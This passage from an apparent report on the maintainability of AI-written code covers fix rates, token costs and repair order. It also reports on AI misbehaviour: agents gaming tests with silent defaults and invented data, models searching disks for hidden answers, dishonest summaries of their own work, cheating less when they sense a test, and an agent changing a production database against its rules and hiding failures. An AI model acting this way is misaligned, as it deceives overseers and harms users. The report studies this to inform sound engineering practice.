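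Over the shorter period that the agent and human data share, 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones needed a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents. That estimate is based on only 74 agent and 95 human pull requests, so the true ratio could plausibly be between 1.10 and 2.39. Pull requests with many commits before merging were the most likely to need a fix afterward. Within the same repository, ten times as many commits went with 6.1 times the odds.

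The study counts only faults that somebody noticed and corrected within a month, in a separate pull request. It would have missed the backup failure in Wu's system, which stayed hidden for 60 days. The figures are therefore a minimum for both groups, and they are least informative about hidden errors and fake data.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the apparent contradictions arise because the studies measured different things. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the later commits to agents' files, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent had opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to its own pull requests. Both can be true if fixes are a small share of later changes. Suppose that AI-written code receives 100 later changes, of which ten are fixes. If the agent makes seven of the fixes and ten of the other 90 changes, people have made 83% of all the changes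 and the agent has made 70% of the fixes.

Other disagreements come from how researchers sort changes into fixes and new features. Xia and Miller's *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) tracked lines of code in 182 repositories. Developers changed or deleted AI-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written ones, but the rate of changes that corrected a defect was 49% higher for AI-written lines. This seems to support the finding on follow-up fixes.

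Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tried a similar analysis on their own data. When they used keywords in commit messages to identify corrections, AI-written code received 32% fewer corrections than human code. When AI models classified the same commits, it received 37% more. Neither difference was statistically significant. In their earlier study, a search for the keyword "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. This made agents' code appear to need far more preventive work than it did.

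The AI models' classifications matched those of human readers about as well as two human readers' matched each other, and much better than the keywords' did. After correction for the models' errors, their classifications put the share of changes that fixed a defect at about one in four for both AI-written and human code. So the evidence that AI-written code needs more fixes is suggestive but not firm. The best support comes from the study that verified each fix individually, but that study has few cases.

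The results also depend on statistical assumptions. A single commit that reformats a project can change thousands of lines at once, so researchers who treat each line as independent evidence will find differences that are really the result of a few events. Rahman and colleagues ran 22 versions of a comparison between Devin's code and human code across repositories. When they treated every line as independent, 15 versions showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner, but only three did when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. For agents that work under closer supervision, mostly Copilot, nearly all the versions suggested that the code lasts at least as long as human code, although many of the differences were not significant.

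Agents and people also often work on different projects, which complicates comparisons between them. Rahman and colleagues reran two other teams' comparisons of individual agents, and the differences disappeared when they compared code only within the same repositories. The one exception was Copilot's code, which lasted longer than human code.

A firmer answer would need people and agents to do the same work. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan such a comparison in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. The paper is a registered report, which sets out the methods before the study is carried out, so it has no results yet. The researchers will take issues that developers resolved before 2021, when human authorship is almost certain, and restore each project to its state just before the fix. GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5 will then try to resolve the same issues without seeing the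 project's history, and the same analysis tools will check both solutions. A drawback of using issues this old is that the human fixes have been public for years, so the models may have learned some of them in training.

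## What these faults cost later, and whether agents can repair them

Counts of fixes and surviving lines record what happened to AI-written code, but not how much work the next person had to do to change it. Few studies measure that work. In *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) reviewed 24 studies, 12 of which assessed maintainability. They concluded that researchers typically infer maintainability from code smells, rule violations and similar properties instead of measuring later effort. The review left out productivity and repair effort, so it may have missed some studies that measure them.

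Opinion surveys are even further from a measurement, because they record what people believe rather than how many extra hours a change took. Gəruslu and colleagues quote an industry report in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code. In a vendor's survey, managers report an explosion of technical debt, but the vendor may sell a tool for reducing that debt.

### How long people take to extend AI-assisted code

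*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured later work on code in an experiment with 151 participants, almost all of them professional developers. First, 76 of them added a feature to a recipe website written in Java, 39 with an AI assistant and 37 without. Then the other 75 each received one of the resulting versions at random and extended it without AI.

The median time for this second task was 136 minutes with AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with code written without AI. The 37-minute difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, so the experiment found no slowdown but can't rule out one of about 22% (38 ÷ 173). Much of the variation was unrelated to the code. Participants who took breaks needed an estimated 2.7 times as long as those who finished in one session.

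The result is reassuring about the assistants of late 2024, when the experiment ran. Most of the AI group used Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an agent. Developers who preferred working with AI went into the AI group, so its code may also reflect differences between the developers. Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second task submitted a valid solution, and some of the others may have given up because of the code they received. Each version also went through just one extension, while tangled structure usually builds up over many.

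### What tangled code costs an agent

The next developer to work on the code may now be an agent, whose effort is easier to record than a person's. Language models read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and AI companies charge for each one. If tangled code makes an agent read more, each change costs more.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested this by giving an agent the same tasks in clean and messy versions of the same programs. They had AI agents create a second version of each of six repositories. The agents made three clean repositories messier, for example by duplicating logic and merging small functions into large ones, and cleaned up three messy ones. Tests checked that both versions of each repository behaved the same. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a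 total of 660 runs.

The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, which is practically no difference. On the cleaner code it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

These savings are uncertain. Six of the tasks were controls, set in code that was identical in both versions, yet on these the agent read 3.8% more tokens in the cleaner repositories, so a difference of a few percent can arise by chance. The agent used fewer input tokens in the cleaner version on 16 of the other 27 tasks. If cleanliness made no difference, a result at least that favourable would occur 22% of the time. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, the tool they used to define "clean" in the experiment.

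Results varied by task, and splitting code helped when it made the relevant part easier for the agent to find. In BCEL, a Java library, the messy version had two functions, each several hundred lines long, that chose between cases. The clean-up replaced each with a short function that called about ten named helpers. On one BCEL task, the agent read 35% fewer tokens because it could search for the right helper by name. In Genie, a program for launching jobs, the clean-up added helpers around a complicated function but left its main logic alone, and the agent read 8% more tokens.

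Reviewing code uses tokens too. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) studied 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 repositories in the AIDev collection. Four AI agents reviewed each pull request, and a fifth applied their comments. The researchers compared token use with the files' CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates from code smells. In an earlier study of 39 commercial codebases, human developers took considerably longer to work on files with low scores.

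| Model | Fewer tokens per CodeHealth point | Fewer tokens for a typical healthy pull request than for an unhealthy one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 4.8% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 21.8% |

The last column compares pull requests of equal size whose files score 9.7 and 2.8. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was about 91,000 tokens per pull request. The agents took more turns to review unhealthy code but did not write more comments about it, so they used more tokens per comment.

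File size may explain the whole association. The median file in the unhealthy group had 2,146 lines, compared with 128 in the healthy group. When Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also controlled for file size, CodeHealth no longer had a detectable effect for any of the three models. They argue that long files are part of what makes code unhealthy, which is plausible, but an observational study can't separate the effect of file size from that of code health. They preregistered their analysis only partially, because the reviews had already begun. One of them works for CodeScene.

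*The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), an experiment from the consultancy Thoughtworks, shows the effect of file size more directly. A developer started with an application written entirely by agents, mostly Claude Code, in which all the code for reading and writing the database had ended up in one file of 17,155 lines. The developer had Claude refactor it, improving its structure without changing what it does. After each step, a fresh agent made the same small addition to the program, and the developer recorded the cost and discarded the addition.

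| Stage of the refactoring | Largest file (lines) | Input tokens per change | Time per change (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it began | 17,155 | 159,564 | 342 |
| After removing repetition | 16,469 | 171,251 | 1,353 |
| Before the last split | 7,225 | 107,205 | 523 |
| At the end | 3,695 | 27,360 | 454 |

Input tokens fell by 83%, although the amount of database code hardly changed. The savings came when the agent could open a small file and ignore the rest. Removing repetition saved nothing by itself, but the developer believes that the earlier steps made good splits possible and that splitting the file at random would have helped less. The developer did not test this.

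The refactoring saved an estimated 132,204 tokens, or about 40 cents, per change. It used at most five million tokens, so it would take at most 38 similar changes to recover them. The changes did not get faster, though slow tests on the developer's machine may have hidden an improvement. The experiment covers one program and one kind of change, and the token counts are estimated from the number of characters the agent reported.

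*Does clean code matter anymore?* describes a smaller test that found no saving from clean design. One program was built twice in ten stages, once with a clean design and once carelessly. Both versions worked and required about the same number of tokens and amount of time. Excluding its unused code, the careless version was shorter, at 900 lines against 1,250.

These results fit together if the cost of running an agent depends mainly on how much code it has to read. SlopCodeBench supports this, since the rising cost per checkpoint followed the length of the code more closely than its erosion. A small, careless program is cheap for an agent to work on, while a huge file is expensive even after someone has removed the repetition. The measured cost is still modest, and none of the experiments measured the cost of hidden errors or fake data.

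### Outages that companies have confirmed

An outage would be a more serious consequence, but linking one to these faults requires the company to confirm that an AI wrote the change and explain what in it failed. Companies have little incentive to disclose both, and the confirmed cases are weak evidence about maintainability.

Replit confirmed the deletion of its customer's live data, but that happened because the agent misused its access, not because of tangled structure or a hidden error. The cause is clear in librealsense, where Copilot's undefined constant broke a script, but this did not lead to an outage.

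Broader statistics can't fill the gap. In a post collected in Fowler's *Recent Changes* (2026), Rachel Laycock of Thoughtworks cites 2025 research by DORA, a long-running programme that studies how companies deliver software. The research linked AI adoption to faster but less stable delivery. This correlation across organisations doesn't separate the effects of poorly structured code from those of changes that were too large or inadequately tested.

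### Whether better agents will repair the debt

If agents keep improving, a team might reasonably leave messy code for a later model to clean up. This argument is partly sound. Developers used to weigh every improvement against an hour or more of their own time, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argues that coding agents change this calculation because code now takes much less effort to type. *The Economics of AI Coding* (2026) describes a developer who took on repetitive refactoring that hadn't been worth the effort before, but who cautions that it is too early to know whether the changes introduced subtle bugs.

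Agents also seem to have become better at refactoring. In an earlier CodeScene white paper, summarised by Thoughtworks, AI refactorings preserved the program's behaviour only 37% of the time. In *CodeHealth as a Prerequisite and Compass for Coding Agents*, a CodeScene researcher reports that about 95% of Claude's refactorings passed the tests. The two figures come from different experiments, so they don't measure the rate of progress. Refactorings that pass the tests can also change behaviour that no test covers.

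Claude removed every detected smell from 52% of files when it could see the CodeHealth score, compared with 5.7% when it could not. Some of that gain may be superficial, like some of the function splits that lowered erosion scores.

The Thoughtworks developer reached a similar conclusion about guidance. The agents' normal routine already included a refactoring step, yet the database file had grown to 17,155 lines. Claude proposed useful changes only after the developer pointed to the file and described its problems. It then skipped the most valuable split, and the developer had to send it back to do it. Its editing scripts often got the indentation wrong. The article does not give the model's version, so newer versions may do better.

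Routine AI review doesn't seem to clean up code along the way either. In the study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, the fifth agent applied the reviewers' comments, and the median change in CodeHealth was zero for all three models. With Claude Sonnet 5, the score fell in 136 pull requests and rose in 95. The agent was asked to apply comments, not to restructure the code, so this is weak evidence about what it could do if asked. In public repositories, AI-written commits have so far removed about as many code smells as they added.

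The code that most needs repair may also be the riskiest to repair. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that AI refactoring breaks healthy code less often than unhealthy code. *Your AI Agent Has a Code Quality Problem*, an engineer's summary of research by CodeScene and Lund University, says that agents break messy code 15% to 30% more often.

Repairs may not last, either. In *Analyzing the ripple effects of refactoring*, Robredo, Esposito and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of most refactorings lasted for fewer than ten later changes. If the same were true of the Thoughtworks file, the saving would disappear long before the 38th change. A split into separate files may well last longer than a typical refactoring, but only if the agents keep the new files small.

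A better model can clean up an old mess, but it can also build a bigger one. Fowler quotes the engineer Steve Yegge on one of Anthropic's models: "Fable 5 finally outbuilt itself, and flailed on me for a week." Yegge expected its successor, Fable 5.1, to fix the problem only for the time being, and warned that developers must firmly limit the size of their systems. This is one engineer's experience, but it shows why waiting for the next model is risky, since the codebase may grow faster than the model's ability.

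The argument is much weaker for hidden errors and fake data, because someone has to find the fault before an agent can repair it. An agent can list every broad exception handler in the shop's code, but it can't tell from the code alone whether $7.90 is a flat rate the owners chose or a number another agent made up. To find out, it needs the delivery company's price list or invoices, or an answer from the owners.

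A later repair can't undo the harm either. Replacing the constant with a real price won't refund customers who paid too much, and repairing a failed backup won't create the copies it missed.

Even an agent with all the necessary records may need direction. Fowler summarises three bug hunts by the engineer Cindy Sridharan, who found that agents could trace each fault to its cause but did not do so unprompted. Giving them a control helped, such as a similar request that succeeded. Sridharan also warned that an agent should collect evidence of what the system did before looking at the code. In the shop, the agent would compare orders that had the correct delivery charge with orders that had a wrong one.

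Such checking takes up a growing part of the work. Sridharan spends about 70% of each day's tokens on verifying changes and only 20% to 30% on creating them. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) reports that participants at a Thoughtworks retreat identified verification as the new bottleneck. Code that takes less effort to generate also takes less effort to restructure, but that is much less help to a team that doesn't know which of its numbers are real.

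A team may therefore be justified in postponing the restructuring of a tangled file that works and rarely changes. Putting off the search for fake data and hidden errors is harder to justify, because they may already be costing money.

### An order for repairs

The order of repairs matters because each fault can interfere with the repair of another. A team that inherits the shop's code should find the fake data first, then expose the hidden errors, record the current behaviour in tests, and only then restructure.

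Fake data should be fixed first because it affects customers now and because tests written around it would make it harder to remove. If a developer writes a test that expects an invented delivery cost of $7.90, correcting the cost later will make the test fail, and an agent told to keep the tests passing may restore the invented figure. The search for fake data should start with records outside the program. The shop can compare a month of delivery charges with the delivery company's invoices, order by order, since overcharges and undercharges may cancel out in the total. Where no real value is available, the code should raise an exception or use a fallback that the owners have approved. The shop must also decide what to do about past orders.

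Hidden errors come next because a broad exception handler can hide mistakes the agent makes during the restructuring. If the agent misspells a variable while moving the price lookup to a new file, the tests may still pass because the handler returns a default price.

Removing every error handler at once would be dangerous in a live service, because some may be catching failures that happen every day. Developers can more safely start by making each handler log the original error and count how often it runs. After a week or two, they can see which failures occur, handle those explicitly and let the others stop the operation.

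The results are now honest enough to record. Developers call a test that captures what existing code does, whether or not anyone planned it that way, a characterisation test. For the shop's tangled order function, it could replay saved orders:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("case", load_recorded_orders())
def test_total_is_unchanged(case, requests_mock):
    requests_mock.get(PRICE_URL, json=case.carrier_reply)
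    assert order_total(case.order) == case.total
```

Each case contains a real order with the customer's personal details removed, the delivery company's reply, and the total the program calculated. The cases should include every country and delivery company the code treats specially, and another test should cover a failed connection. Someone should check a sample of the totals by hand, because these tests will preserve any mistake still in the code.

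Restructuring should come last. The Thoughtworks developer's plan split each refactoring into small steps and tested each one, which makes it easier to find the step that broke something. The team should start with large files that people or agents change often, because each later change will then take less work. A person should choose or at least approve the new boundaries, and check that a typical change now touches fewer files or requires less reading.

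This order has one exception. If a function is so tangled that nobody can tell where a price comes from, a developer may have to move the price lookup into its own function before checking it. That change should be as small as possible, and the rest of the function should stay unchanged until it has tests.

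## Why agents write such code, and how far instructions help

Repairs don't last if the next agent reintroduces the same faults. Whether a written instruction can prevent that depends partly on why agents write such code. AI companies publish little about how they train their models, so most explanations are inferred from what the models do.

### How a test can reward a hidden error

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that the tasks come from real software repositories and that an attempt counts as a success if the tests pass.

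Suppose that one task is to show the delivery price on the shop's order page. The training machine has no internet connection, so every request to the delivery company fails, and the only test checks that the page loads:

```python
def test_order_page_loads(client):
    response = client.get("/orders/1042")
    assert response.status_code == 200
```

If `get_shipping_price` raises `ShippingPriceUnavailable` and nothing handles it, the page doesn't load and the test fails. Returning 0 instead lets the page load and the test pass, but it makes delivery free. A careful version that catches the exception and displays "price unavailable" also passes, but it takes more code and scores no better than returning 0.

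Suppose the model makes ten attempts. Six raise the exception and fail, scoring 0, while four silently return 0 and pass, scoring 1. The average score is 0.4. A common training method compares each attempt's score with that average, so each silent attempt gets +0.6 and each of the others gets −0.4. Training then makes the silent version more likely next time.

Such tasks don't have to be common. Suppose 100 training tasks involve an outside service, and it works normally in 90 of them, so the error handling never matters. If eight of the other ten tasks only check that the program finishes, and two check that it raises the right exception, an agent that always returns a default value on failure passes eight and fails two. Adding enough tests that deliberately break the connection and expect an exception would reverse the incentive.

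### What outsiders infer and what Anthropic has observed

The AI researcher Karpathy (2025) complained on social media that reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions", even unlikely ones. One person replied that models even insert fake values so that a function can never fail. Karpathy admitted not knowing what the laboratories were doing, so this explanation is an inference from the code, like Goedecke's similar guess about fallbacks.

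Twiss proposed a different cause after GPT-5 replaced a missing column with row numbers. If companies train assistants on whether users accept their code, the training rewards plausible output even when it is wrong, because a user may see that a program runs and accept it before checking its numbers. This is also a guess, but it could explain fake data in tasks that have no tests, which the first explanation can't.

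Gui's experiment gives some support to the idea that models learn shortcuts. Gui gave models hard programming problems in an environment where they could not obtain the answer. Nearly every model tried to find it anyway. They searched the repository's history for the real fix, then git's internal storage, and then the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned this in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, but the experiment only observed models after training, so it can't show where the habit came from. Looking for an answer is also different from hiding an exception, though both can turn a failing test into a passing one.

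Anthropic's observations are stronger evidence because the company can see its own training. Digital Applied (2026), a web agency, summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In coding environments with a high risk of cheating, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and Anthropic classed 6% as actively exploitative. A September 2026 commentary, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, reports that the company paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the training data.

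These observations show that training can teach a model to exploit its grader, but not that broad exception handlers come from the same source. Human-written code contains plenty of these handlers, and a model may also have learned them from such code earlier in training.

### Missing information and pressure to finish

Some causes come from the task rather than from training. An agent usually reads only part of a large codebase, and in many setups it starts each session without the previous conversation. If it hasn't read the file that contains `get_shipping_price`, it may write a second version of that function. If it has no key for the delivery company's service, it can't make a real request and may fake the result, as in DAPLab's journal app.

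An agent could stop and ask for the missing key, but its instructions often discourage this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers, recommends a prompt that tells the model to persist until it has finished the task and not to end with questions unless it is truly blocked. If details are missing, the model should "make reasonable assumptions and complete a working version of the feature." OpenAI refined this prompt against internal tests of qualities including correctness, completeness and "bias for action".

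This is good advice for many details, since few developers want a question about every button label. But if a product has no recorded weight, an agent may treat 500 grams as a reasonable assumption, and the feature will work with it. The prompt doesn't separate assumptions that a developer can easily change later from invented facts that affect what customers pay.

A team can do more about these causes than about training. It can give the agent a test account with the delivery company, point it to the existing function, and tell it which missing facts should make it stop.

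### Shortcut rates in newer models

Anthropic has measured one of these faults directly. It asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing, and counted the dishonest summaries. Digital Applied gives these rates from the June 2026 system card:

| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
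| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

This is a large improvement, so the older studies of false reports probably overstate the problem for newer Claude models. But the test is narrower than real work, because the failures were already in the session and the model only had to report them. In real work, an agent may never run its final version, and then it has no failure to report. Mythos 5 was also more likely to describe a real bug as a design decision than to flag it, which a reviewer could easily miss.

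Outside testers have compared newer models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measured "reward hacking", or exploiting a flaw in how success is measured instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives results for more of the models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a second benchmark, by Goodhart Labs, which places models in environments with a tempting shortcut.

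| Model | Gray Swan | Goodhart Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | about 30% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | – |

The gap between the top three models and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the top three is much less certain. If Gray Swan ran about 125 trials per model, 0.8% is one trial and 4.1% is about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two Claude models tie on one benchmark and differ threefold on the other, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Neither benchmark measures broad exception handlers or fake data in ordinary code. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using.

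peralice's account of Fable 5.2 contains a warning for reviewers. The model's explanations seemed so honest that peralice first took the cases marked as cheating for errors by the automatic grader. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, and that the differences changed what the solution did. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

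### Whether a warning changes the behaviour

If models take shortcuts, the obvious response is to tell them not to. Anthropic tested this with tasks that no honest solution could complete. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of attempts in which each model cheated:

| Task and model | No warning | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
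| Coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's screen, Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Using a computer's screen, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The warning reduced cheating in three of the four comparisons and increased it in the fourth. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a similar pattern across 22 models on security tasks. The strictest warning cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four models.

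How well an instruction works may depend on the kind of habit it has to overcome. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that models try to look as if they performed well. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes two ways training could produce this. Training could instil reflexes that a model repeats even when they bring no benefit, or it could teach the model to pursue high scores flexibly, adapting to whatever it believes someone is measuring.

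If the behaviour is a reflex, explaining that exceptions are welcome would not easily stop it, because the model would tend to do it even without a reason. *ParanoiaEval* fits this view, as it found that models often added unnecessary precautions even when the code ruled out the failure.

A model that pursues scores flexibly would behave well mainly when there are signs that someone will check. In one environment, peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This is a single environment, but it suggests that the newer model can avoid the shortcut and does so more often when there are signs that its behaviour is being tested. A low rate on a recognisable test may therefore not carry over to everyday work.

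### What OpenAI tells developers to write

OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex includes rules against hiding errors. It says "No broad catches or silent defaults" and forbids "success-shaped fallbacks", which are values that make a failure look like a result. Code must pass errors to the caller or show them openly, and a function may not return early on invalid input without a log entry or notification. To limit duplication, the model must search for existing code before it adds a helper. OpenAI probably wrote these rules because it had seen these faults, but its guide gives no figures for how often they occur or how much the rules help.

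OpenAI's guide to its newer models, *Using GPT-6.2*, says GPT-6.2 Astra tends to write "more efficient, high-quality code than its predecessors" but gives no measurements. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the earlier GPT-6 Astra had worse erosion than GPT-5.5, so a newer model doesn't necessarily write better-structured code.

The sample coding prompt for GPT-6.2 includes instructions to write readable code, reuse existing functions, and avoid unnecessary layers. It has no rule about exception handling or default values, so a team that wants one has to add it. It also limits new tests to those that someone requests, that the project requires, or that would catch a specific regression existing tests miss. A team that wants every fallback tested should state this as a project requirement.

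OpenAI still encourages GPT-6.2 to keep working when details are unclear, but with better safeguards than before. The model should make reversible assumptions and state them. If it does, its final message will mention the invented 500 grams, and a reader can object. An assumption about price can be reversed in the code, but customers may already have paid before anyone does so.

### An instruction file for the shipping service

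A project instruction file can specify which fallback the shop's owners approved, which general advice can't do. Codex looks for `AGENTS.md` files in the user's settings folder and in each folder from the top of the repository down to the current one. It places their contents near the start of the conversation, before the user's request. A rule in a deeper folder overrides one from higher up, so the order service can have its own rules. Claude Code uses a similar file called `CLAUDE.md`.

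For the shipping-price code, a short file is enough:

```markdown
# Shipping prices: rules for coding agents

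## Failures
- If there is no usable price, raise `ShippingPriceUnavailable`
  and attach the original error.
- `get_shipping_price` must never return 0, a default or an example.
- The only approved fallback is the flat rate in `quote_for_checkout`.
  Ask before adding another.
- Do not write `except:` or `except Exception`.

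## Data
- Keep sample data and mocks in `tests/`.
- If a weight, price or key is missing, stop and report it.
  This rule overrides any instruction to make assumptions.

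## Structure
- Search this folder for an existing function before writing one.
- Give each delivery company its own pricing function. Do not add
  company or country cases to `order_shipping`.

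## Before you finish
- For each new outside call, add a test with a broken connection.
- Run `pytest tests/shipping` after your last edit.
- List what you ran, what you did not run, and what still uses a mock.
```

Most of these rules name a function, an exception or a command, so a reviewer can quickly see whether the agent followed them. "Handle errors properly" would be much weaker, because an agent could treat returning 0 as proper handling. The file also gives an alternative to each forbidden shortcut. For example, the agent can report a missing product weight or ask for approval when it needs a fallback.

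To avoid a conflict between "no silent defaults" and "make reasonable assumptions", the rule about missing data applies only to facts about products, prices and accounts. The agent can still choose variable names or page layouts without asking.

A team can check whether such a file makes a difference. For example, it can ask an agent to connect a second delivery company without supplying a key, ten times with the file and ten times without, and count how often the agent invents a price. The team should repeat the check when it changes models, because the same warning had different effects on different models in Anthropic's tests.

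### The prompt experiment on SlopCodeBench

The best evidence on instructions about structure comes from SlopCodeBench. In its main runs, Orlanski and colleagues asked agents only to solve the specification. They repeated the benchmark on three models with two longer prompts. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they asked for clean code in sensibly grouped files without oversized functions, and listed habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting, long `if`/`else` chains, trivial wrappers and abnormal exception handlers. The "plan-first" prompt listed many of the same habits and added instructions to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct, and then refactor.

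| Model | Prompt | Strict (%) | Core (%) | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2 | 60.7 | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2 | 57.1 | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2 | 62.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 10.7 | 62.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2 | 61.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7 | 63.3 | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
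| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 14.8 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2 | 63.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2 | 67.3 | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts improved structure in all three models. For GPT-5.5, the anti-slop prompt cut erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human repositories' average of 0.34. Some of this gain may reflect the scoring, because the prompt named several patterns that the benchmark counts as verbose, including variables used only once. As with the function splits in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, the code may not have become easier to change by as much as the score improved.

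The structural improvement came with a loss of correctness for GPT-5.5, whose strict success fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the anti-slop prompt, or from 29 of the 196 checkpoints to 18. This loss is less certain than the gain in structure. If the checkpoints were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and the true chance is probably higher because one early mistake can fail every later checkpoint. The same prompt did not lower GPT-5.3 Codex's strict score. The plan-first prompt lowered the strict score in all three models but slightly raised the core score, so the agents handled the stated requirements at least as well and presumably missed more of the unusual cases.

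Orlanski and colleagues don't establish why correctness fell. Agents told to avoid extra defensive checks may also have left out some that the hidden tests require. If so, a rule against unnecessary checks should also specify where checks belong, for example where data enters the program.

Even with the prompts, quality generally got worse from the first checkpoint to the last, except for GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt. The wording of the anti-slop prompt may be partly responsible. After the first checkpoint, it told the agent to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages reorganising older code. But the plan-first prompt asked for refactoring every time, and quality still declined. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

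A team that expects to maintain its code for years may accept a 12% higher cost for a better starting structure, but it should check correctness separately and can't rely on the same instruction to keep the structure good. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, feedback after each change kept GPT-6 Luna's erosion far lower than advice alone did, though the model achieved this mostly by splitting functions.

### When an agent knows the rule and breaks it

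*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent that broke the written rules it had been given, during thirteen days of trouble with one feature. Meiklejohn was building Zabriskie, an app for live music fans, mostly with Claude Code. A background program was supposed to check every 60 seconds whether a concert had started and, if so, mark it as live. Because the server lacked time zone data, the program at first skipped every concert, and it logged no error.

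On 2 April, Meiklejohn told the agent that a band was already on stage and the app had not detected it. The agent changed the concert's status directly in the production database. Its written rules required all database changes to go through migrations, which are scripts stored with the code, and Meiklejohn had repeated this several times. The direct change also removed the only chance to see whether the real repair worked.

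That repair contained a fallback that assumed a 7 p.m. start for any concert without a start time. The next evening's concert was in the database twice, once with its real start time of 7:30 and once with none. The copy without a start time went live first, and the fans who had signed up for the real entry received no notification.

Meiklejohn required the agent to record each of its mistakes. After 64 incidents, the log looked like this, with some incidents in more than one category:

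| Type of mistake | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Released a change without testing it | 31 |
| Knew a rule and broke it | 19 |
| Hid a failure | 13 |
| Did not consider how users would experience the change | 11 |
| Did not check an assumption | 9 |

Each incident also required a safeguard. When Meiklejohn asked for one, the agent first recorded a promise to check its queries against real data, then added a similar sentence to `CLAUDE.md`. Meiklejohn rejected both and came to accept only mechanical barriers, such as a program that blocks direct changes to the database. Meiklejohn writes that the agent will comply with such barriers but will work around written instructions. By April there were 56 of these safeguards, and some kinds of incident had become less frequent.

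The evidence for this conclusion is limited to one developer, one app and a log that the agent kept about itself. The log records 19 times that the agent broke known rules but not how often it followed them, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it. Meiklejohn doesn't report how much the number of incidents fell, and other things changed in the same period. The agent said it had put urgency first, but a model's account of its own reasons may be no more reliable than its other reports. In SlopCodeBench, written instructions did change the code considerably, which contradicts the strongest version of the conclusion.

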